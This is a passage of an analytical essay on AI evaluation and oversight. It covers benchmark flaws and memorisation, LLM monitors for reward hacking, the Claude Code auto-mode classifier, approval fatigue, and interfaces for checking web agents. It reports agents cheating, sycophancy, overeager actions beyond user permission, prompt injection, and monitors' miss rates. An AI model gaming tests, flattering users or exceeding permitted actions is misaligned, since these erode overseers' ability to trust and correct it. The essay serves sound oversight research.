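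METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. METR therefore set aside one summary score and relied on others, whose logs it may not have seen. Publishing all three estimates was much more informative than publishing 11.3 hours alone, because readers could see that the result depended on a scoring rule. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

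### Tests that rejected correct code

A log can show that an agent cheated, but the test's answer key may also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 problems from real bug reports in Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the project's code and writes a fix. It solves the problem if the fix passes every hidden test, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

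By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

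In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the report never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One report described a single mathematical bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

The audit covered problems that models tended to fail, so its 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems numbered about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The Decoder nevertheless reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

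Some high scores also came partly from memorisation. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce specific details of some problems or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. Because faulty tests lower the score and memorised answers raise it, nobody can work out a model's real ability from the total.

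OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended that other developers do the same. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason, because leaked answers can make rivals' models look better than they are. But OpenAI published examples from the tests that readers can check, and it found that its own model was among those reproducing answers from memory.

### The case for a single number

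Reviewers still need scores despite these failures, because the logs can be too long to read. The logs from Kapoor and colleagues' runs contain about 2.5 billion tokens from language model calls. At an ordinary reading speed of 20,000 tokens an hour, one person would need about 60 working years to read them. Much of that text is probably repetitive, but reading even a tenth of it would take about six years.

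Scores also make comparisons possible. Kapoor and colleagues made 36 matched comparisons of models with and without extra reasoning effort, and the extra effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. This would be hard to notice by reading individual logs, where a longer chain of reasoning usually looks more careful. But the result depends on the models having faced the same tasks under the same conditions, and most of the benchmarks were too expensive to run more than once.

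A fixed score also helps keep reviewers from giving striking anecdotes too much weight. One disastrous conversation may represent a common fault or a very rare one, and rereading it won't show which. Reviewers who choose their own examples can find what they expect, as researchers did when they labelled a neuron from its strongest examples. Someone who wants a release to go ahead can also dismiss a tester's unease more easily than a drop in a score that everyone agreed on beforehand.

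The defence of summary scores is strongest when the score covers what matters and someone has checked how the tests mark the answers. Developers can keep the score and add one of several checks that take less work, though each has its own error rates.

### Splitting a score into groups

The simplest addition to a summary score is a separate score for each kind of task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models recognise reward hacking in the records of other models. The two best models with complete results were right about 93% of the time overall, but the top four were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long records of agents using tools than on the other material. Someone who chose a monitor for agents by its overall score would overestimate its accuracy on such records.

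Accuracy scores based on few examples are uncertain. One type of hacking in the same benchmark had at most 43 examples, and the best accuracy on it among the four stronger models was 72%. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 85%.

The same difficulty affects the invented example. If each version had been tested on a different random set of 100 rare tasks, a fall from 40 passes to 35 could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a real decline of that size, the developer would need about 1,500 rare tasks for each version. Using the same tasks for both versions helps, but even if the new version failed five tasks that the old one passed and passed none that the old one failed, chance would produce a result this lopsided about one time in 16.

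Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a developer checks 20 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed when nothing has. Choosing a few important groups in advance reduces this problem, but it would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025 unless someone had chosen sycophancy as one of them and written tests for it.

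### Reading a sample

Instead of reading every log, reviewers can read some chosen at random. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many are enough. If a fault appears in a share p of the logs and a reader recognises it with probability H, the chance of finding nothing in n logs is:

(1 − p × H)ⁿ

To rule out a fault in 5% of logs, reviewers want a less than 5% chance of finding no cases if the fault is that common. Mohl and colleagues assumed that people catch 80% of faults and an automated reader catches 50%. People would then have to read about 75 logs without finding a case, and the automated reader about 120.

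Reading seventy-five logs takes a few days at most for short tasks, and is a much better use of time than reading a handful of favourites. But for a fault that occurs in one log out of a thousand, human readers would need to read about 3,700 logs by the same formula. A random sample is therefore good for finding common faults that the score doesn't reflect, such as agents regularly looking up answers, but poor for finding rare disasters. The calculation also assumes that the reader's detection rate is known. To measure it, Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed faults, which could mean reading 1,000 logs even if one in ten had a fault.

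### Language models that read logs

Language models can read every log, and developers increasingly use them for this. Kapoor and colleagues checked some of their automated reader's flags by hand and found that 87% to 100% were correct, depending on the benchmark. This figure, called precision, doesn't measure how many problems the reader missed. The team didn't measure that, because checking long logs for missed problems takes much more work.

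Mohl and colleagues estimated the misses by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for four kinds of flaw in benchmark logs, then comparing the results with human judgments.

| Flaw in the benchmark | GPT-5.4: caught / false alarms | Sonnet 4.6: caught / false alarms | Flag from either: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could see the answer | 70% / 16% | 42% / 5% | 75% / 20% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% / 3% | 45% / 11% | 61% / 13% |
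| Answer easy to guess | 93% / 14% | 44% / 6% | 93% / 17% |
| Broken tool | 74% / 11% | 17% / 8% | 78% / 17% |

The two models have almost the same sensitivity (d′) to exposed answers, at about 1.5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.4 for Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 looks far better in the first row because Sonnet 4.6 had a higher threshold for raising a flag, so a different instruction might close most of the gap. For broken tools, Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity was only about 0.5, compared with 1.9 for GPT-5.4, and lowering its threshold would mostly add false alarms. These estimates are rough because the researchers had few confirmed faults. The people who judged the logs could also see what the automated readers had written, which may have made their judgments agree more often with the readers' output.

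Many false alarms arose because the automated readers lacked context. They treated missing software in CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing it is part of the task. They also flagged almost every log from a hacking benchmark in which agents are supposed to look for hidden information. Judging by the published figures, only about one in six of GPT-5.4's flags for broken tools was right. The flags are still useful if a person checks them, and Mohl and colleagues found real flaws this way that random reading would probably have missed.

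False alarms become a bigger burden when faults are rare. In Quan and colleagues' test, the model with the lowest false alarm rate wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest records. If one record in a thousand contained reward hacking, a reviewer would have to check about 23 flags for each real case, even if the model missed none. It would also miss some cases, and the four strongest models' detection rates were 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the long agent records than on the other material.

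Automated readers do best when the rules are clear. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 checked for cheating on unambiguous programming-contest problems and made one known mistake, a false alarm. *EvilGenie* predicts worse results on large code bases with more complicated goals. Agreement between two models is limited evidence that they are right. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two models agreed on 93.6% of runs, but on a set of deliberately difficult cases, human judges agreed with the models' shared verdict in only 18 of 23.

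OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a larger comparison, from an audit of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 to be broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely to say that a task's main flaw was tests that let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

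An automated reader could have helped with GPT-4o even with a fairly high error rate, because OpenAI needed to compare two versions, not judge every conversation correctly. Suppose the reader catches 70% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 16% of the others, the rates for GPT-5.4 in the first row of the table. If sycophancy rose from 5% of replies to 15%, the share of replies flagged would rise from 18.7% to 24.1%. About 900 conversations from each version would usually be enough to detect that difference. The comparison assumes the reader is equally accurate on both versions, which may be false if the new version's sycophancy is more subtle. Someone would also have to tell the reader to look for sycophancy, and in April 2025 the best reason to do so was that a few testers felt the model was slightly off.

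## Permission prompts in a coding agent

When a coding agent shows a permission prompt, the user judges one action that the agent is about to take. This is a much narrower judgment than the one OpenAI's reviewers made about a whole model from a handful of scores. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it stops before most of these actions and waits for the user's answer.

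Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt. Under the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), it gives a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command itself, "npm test". It then asks whether to proceed and offers four answers:

- Yes
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that start with "npm test"
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which a program makes these decisions
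- No

Three of the four answers let the command run, and none of the four means "unsure". The user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no, but a comment on a yes reaches Claude only after the command has run. A user with doubts therefore has to answer no and put the question in the comment. Claude Code saves the "don't ask again" answer as a rule for future sessions in the same repository (the folder that holds a project's code), so one click can replace hundreds of later reviews.

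A permission prompt shows a command's text but not its effects. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same clean-up command may delete only temporary files in one project but delete source code in another. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and links 31 of them to prompts that gave users too little information.

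Permission prompts also leave out earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient and file name look fine, but the file contains the raw invoices.

### Approval fatigue and rejected plans

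Approval fatigue means that people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its reports to automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

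Knowing the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. These developers had higher odds than the others of approving actions without close review (odds ratio 2.76, 95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) therefore warns tool makers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish.

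Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, but only 3% of single permission prompts. It takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan describes the whole task in ordinary language and users see far fewer of them. But neither figure is a detection rate. If a share p of prompts is dangerous, users refuse a share H of the dangerous prompts and a share F of the safe ones, then:

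rejection rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and users reject 30. The rejection rate is 3% whether those 30 include all 10 dangerous prompts or none of them.

People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. On the screen that presents a plan, the option for rejecting it is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. Someone who wants a different database will choose this option even if the plan is safe. To compare how well people detect faults, Anthropic would have to plant the same fault in some plans and some single prompts, and count how many people caught it in each.

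### One dangerous command per session

For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and Anthropic recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

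Testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

The decline fits both approval fatigue and the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. But part of it may have occurred because the late figure includes more careless people, since testers who clicked through prompts quickly would probably have reached their fiftieth sooner. Rarity alone can't explain such a low rate. Searchers in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment missed far fewer of their rare targets, but they knew what they were looking for, whereas nobody had asked these testers to look for dangerous commands.

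Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. Testers refused 143 commands in all, so both the testers and the classifier caught 143 − 6 = 137. Neither caught the remaining 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
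| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses rather than 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to catch, which makes people less useful as a second check.

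### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product that did well in the study, and it published the results in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The developer Simon Willison (2026) finds it easy to believe that auto mode is safer than constant approval requests, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it reads. Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the tester study.

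The testers' situation could have biased the result in either direction. They were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed, and they might reasonably have assumed that a test environment was safe. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, roughly the rate at which real users reject prompts, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their threshold (c) about 1.5, meaning they could somewhat tell dangerous commands from safe ones but rarely objected. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, the same rate as for dangerous ones, they were guessing. Anthropic could presumably calculate the true figure from the same sessions. Interpreting the classifier's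 89% also requires its false alarm rate in those sessions.

Anthropic also does not say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the classifier's result depends heavily on how it judged those few, and the figures in the table are less certain than one would expect from 1,053 trials.

The article also compares real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A language model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have done different work. The flagging system may also have picked up more harmless sessions in one mode, which would lower that mode's percentage. To compare the risks properly,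 Anthropic would need to count serious harms among all sessions in each mode.

In another test, Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The test is therefore good evidence that these models resisted those particular attacks, but little evidence of how well the classifier works.

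### The classifier's own errors

Anthropic had measured the classifier's errors on real work in March. Claude Code lets some routine actions, such as reading files, run without review. The classifier checks riskier ones, such as most commands, in two stages. First, a quick filter gives a yes-or-no result, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model processes the same information again with step-by-step reasoning before deciding.

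| March results | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. For example, a user asks Claude to cancel a job, and Claude picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to a colleague.

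The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms but lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. In signal detection terms, it raises sensitivity from about 2.9 to 3.6 and the threshold from about −0.1 to 0.8. These estimates are rough because the dangerous and ordinary actions came from different collections. The trade makes sense for long sessions. If the classifier reviews 200 ordinary actions, the quick filter alone would wrongly block about 17, while both stages together would block about one. A false alarm usually leads only to a retry, because Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for another way.

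The 17% comes from only about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, and so can't include actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for the action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

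The classifier did much worse in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks with a clear purpose but an unclear target, extent of changes or level of risk. Across the 160 actions it judged, the classifier allowed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Because it blocked good and bad actions at almost the same rate, its sensitivity, or ability to tell them apart, was about zero.

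Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's because the tasks were so different. Real users are often vague, but few sessions consist entirely of hard cases. The test also dates from April, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Together, the results suggest that the 89% from the tester study applies to clearly dangerous commands and that the rate is lower when the danger depends on what the user meant.

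### Leaving out the agent's own account

In the March version, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions, such as the exact command it was about to run. Anthropic removed everything Claude had written to the user, the descriptions attached to its commands, and the results its tools returned.

Anthropic removes Claude's messages from the classifier's input because Claude might write a persuasive but false justification, for example that the user had already agreed to an action, and the classifier might believe it. It also removes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions from a web page or a file, which the classifier might follow.

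The narrower view also worked better on the overeager actions in tests than a version that included Claude's messages and the tool results. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's descriptions of events less influence on the decision. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic does not give figures for these comparisons, and with only 52 overeager actions, small differences between the versions could be due to chance.

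Anthropic admits that the classifier can't distinguish details Claude looked up from details it made up. For example, Claude might try to cancel "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against hostile instructions.

Later versions of the classifier receive more information, but the additions don't rely on Claude's account of events. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code itself now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. The useful distinction seems to be between facts that another program has checked and the agent's explanation of its own behaviour.

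People who answer permission prompts get no such protection. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation puts the description "Run the test suite" above the command, and the user has usually been reading Claude's messages. Hiding the description could make some users examine the command more carefully, but others would no longer understand what they were approving. Anthropic tested the narrower view on a language model that can read any command, so the result may not apply to people.

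### Fewer prompts or more attentive reviewers

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by removing most of the prompts. It began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026 and has since extended the default to terminal sessions on every plan. Users can switch back to manual mode or write rules that force a prompt for chosen commands. Claude Code also resumes asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

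This changed who auto mode was for. In March, Anthropic described it as a large improvement for people who skipped every prompt, and arguably a step backwards for those who considered each action carefully. The August study suggests that few people are that careful, which is a reasonable basis for a default. But the default doesn't help the careful minority, who may not realise that the classifier will miss some actions they would have refused.

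*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues for interfaces and working conditions that keep people thinking. A coding agent's user has to do a job and supervise the agent at the same time, and the agent produces more material than anyone can follow. As people hand over more of the work, they lose the skills and situational awareness they need to notice a mistake, so they are least prepared when a rare failure occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

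Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, the agent itself may learn to write whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The robot hand learned to block the camera in the same way, except that its evaluators were misled by a bad viewing angle rather than by fatigue.

The paper answers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by pointing out that agents demand more of them. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as the work proceeds. But this is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. Much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from early studies of writing and chat, so it can't show how quickly programmers lose the ability to supervise a coding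 agent.

The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgment. Their proposals include automated checks and reviewing related actions in one batch. They would make better use of the attention saved, for instance by adding a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" to important prompts. They also propose enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and assigning review to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval.

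With the current prompts, the overlap figures favour Anthropic, since people stopped only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. But the study compared the classifier with only one kind of prompt, so it doesn't show that people would do as badly with a better one. Hossain and colleagues tested four displays, each with 20 volunteers who made 12 decisions. The table counts a refusal as an objection, so refusing a safe request is a false alarm.

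| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23.4 s |
| User's original instructions and a full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33.2 s |

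With fuller displays, the volunteers seemed to become better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also more willing to refuse both kinds. Most of the gain came from the extra information. The last display's advantage over the log could be due to chance. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the last display, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance.

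Volunteers using the simplest display refused 45% of requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Much of that gap is probably because half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe. A fuller display may help less when unsafe requests are rare and the reviewer has already answered fifty prompts.

The last, fuller display also takes longer to review. At the median times in the table, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes with this display, compared with 27 minutes with the short description. Few programmers would accept that. But if a classifier handled the routine actions and left five difficult ones for the user, reviewing those five with the fuller display would take less than three minutes. However, the user would never see an action that the classifier had wrongly allowed.

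Facts about a command's effects could help the classifier too. Wu and colleagues ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave a language model a short report of the effects before letting the changes go through. Giving the model this report reduced harm from 17.6% to 7.8% of dangerous tasks, and wrongful blocks from 61.8% to 1.0% of harmless tasks. Systems that judged only text, including auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, had trouble separating dangerous commands from harmless ones with the same wording. Wu and colleagues did not show the reports to people, so it is unknown whether the reports would also make human approval more accurate.

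Mitchell and colleagues also propose canaries, known errors that an organisation plants in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's tester study was in effect a canary test. A company could run the same test on its own programmers and offer a break or more training to those who miss the planted command. Canaries would also make dangerous prompts slightly less rare. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge performance.

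## Step logs and summaries of a web agent's work

A user who answers permission prompts judges each action before it happens. Many people would rather let an agent work alone and check the result afterwards, which means piecing together what it did from a record. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes five agents working together to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

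Most of a web agent's step log does not help anyone check the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. The average run had about 12 steps, but only about three contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. The rest were steps such as failed attempts, retries and scrolling. A designer could therefore hide about three-quarters of the log without losing evidence, provided that a person or program can identify which steps to keep.

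*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) compared several displays in three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web agent. The interface's full trace contains the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

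### An estimated price at the aquarium

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got a wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts at a question about the Seattle Aquarium.

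The aquarium question was how much a family would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. The family had two adults and children aged five and two. If a is the price of an adult ticket, y and t are the prices for the older and younger child, and p is the total cost of the passes, then:

saving = 4 × (2a + y + t) − p

In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. If the estimate was $5 too high, the calculated saving was $20 too high, even though the arithmetic was correct. Only three participants noticed the estimate. Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, or investigated only when something in it seemed unlikely, and a plausible saving gave them no reason to investigate.

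The three participants who noticed the estimate still did not reach the correct answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and one participant wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching the browser at the right moment.

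The 10 wrong results out of 12 include errors that nobody saw and errors that people saw but could not correct, so they don't measure how often people missed errors. People also disagreed about what counted as an error. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough.

### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter views and tested them in a second study. Eight of its 12 participants had also taken part in the first. This time the agent had already finished, and participants had to decide whether its answer was correct or say that they had too little information. The researchers prepared the shorter views by hand and kept the full trace available beside them.

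The flowchart view showed the agent's main actions as boxes, with arrows for their order. The citation view gave a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification view listed the requirements that a correct answer must meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had satisfied. It separately listed assumptions the agent had made about things the user never specified, such as that a museum membership did not need to cover guests.

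| View | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Time on wrong answers | Time on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 427 s | 320 s |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 294 s | 574 s |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 542 s | 492 s |

The specification view did best, but each view had its own three tasks, so some of the differences between views may come from the tasks. The flowchart tasks included finding a particular version of the dog genome, while two of the specification tasks were about local gyms. The scoring also varied, since "insufficient information" counted as a correct judgment for both wrong answers in the citation view but for only one of the two in each of the other views.

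The specification view also took longest overall, partly because people left it to consult the full trace. They did this eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. The trace may therefore have helped them catch some of the errors more than the lists did. The times also include thinking aloud and writing an explanation, so an ordinary review would be shorter.

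When participants ranked the four displays by preference, the specification came first, with an average rank of 2.1, and the full trace came last, with 3.0. Eight participants also ranked the displays by how well they would support validation, and the full trace came first, at about 2.0, slightly ahead of the specification at 2.25. Participants disliked reading the trace but valued its detail. The study did not test the trace alone, so it can't show whether they were right to value the trace's detail.

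### Reasonable steps and hidden choices

When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But sensible steps are weak evidence of a correct answer if wrong answers usually come from sensible steps too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and its steps look reasonable in 90% of the runs with right answers and 80% of those with wrong ones. Among the runs that look reasonable, 47% of the answers would be wrong.

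The flowchart encouraged this mistake because it showed what the agent had set out to do at each step but little about how well it did it. In one question, the agent had to find highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that several people with children had recommended. It named two trails, but only one was among the four correct answers. A box for reading the reviews of each hike would look the same whether or not the agent had read them properly. Seeing the steps may also have made the answer seem justified, just as seeing the price of a bathroom may have made inflated apartment prices seem justified to the people who accepted them.

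A list of assumptions is more useful because it shows where the agent could have chosen differently. For the aquarium, two lines would have been enough: the youth price was an estimate, and the family lived outside the state. A parent could have quickly checked the second without knowing anything about the agent's browsing. Six participants praised the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. One participant also liked that the specification showed what the agent could not find, which the other two views did not.

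The study didn't test the assumptions separately from the requirements, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the assumptions. The researchers also ticked a requirement whenever the agent described it as satisfied in its trace, even if the agent was mistaken. A program that builds such a list from the trace alone could easily repeat the error, and it would also have to recognise every unstated choice before listing it.

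### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the most promising elements into one interface. It kept the full trace and added requirements, assumptions and a short summary. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had too little information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking an item highlighted the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the results in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per result and could use a browser freely.

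| | Full trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught (of 24) | 13 | 13 | – |
| Right results rejected (of 24) | 2 | 0 | – |
| All judgments that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
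| Confidence when people accepted a right result | 5.1 | 4.7 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. By these counts, the detection rate was 54% with both interfaces, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms.

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction because limited samples tend to exaggerate it. For two separate groups of measurements:

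g = J × (new average − old average) / S

J ≈ 1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1)

S is the pooled standard deviation, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the total number of measurements minus two. People caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and S was about 62 seconds, so the uncorrected value is −0.67. With 13 times for each interface, J is 0.97 and g is −0.65. If the times follow bell curves, the average catch with the new interface was faster than about three-quarters of catches with the old one. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

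A study of 12 people supports only cautious conclusions. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not have made error finding faster. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. A typical study in which 12 people try both designs has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.18 with the same reliability would require around 240 people.

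The intervals for the time and confidence figures are probably too narrow, because they treat repeated judgments by the same person as independent. The figures also compare only the occasions when people happened to catch or miss an error, and these may involve different people and tasks for each interface.

The most worrying pattern, in the last two rows of the table, is that the new interface may have made reviewers' confidence less useful as a warning of errors. With the full trace, people were about 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one. With the new interface, they were on average slightly more confident when they accepted a wrong result. This comparison rests on only 11 missed errors for each interface.

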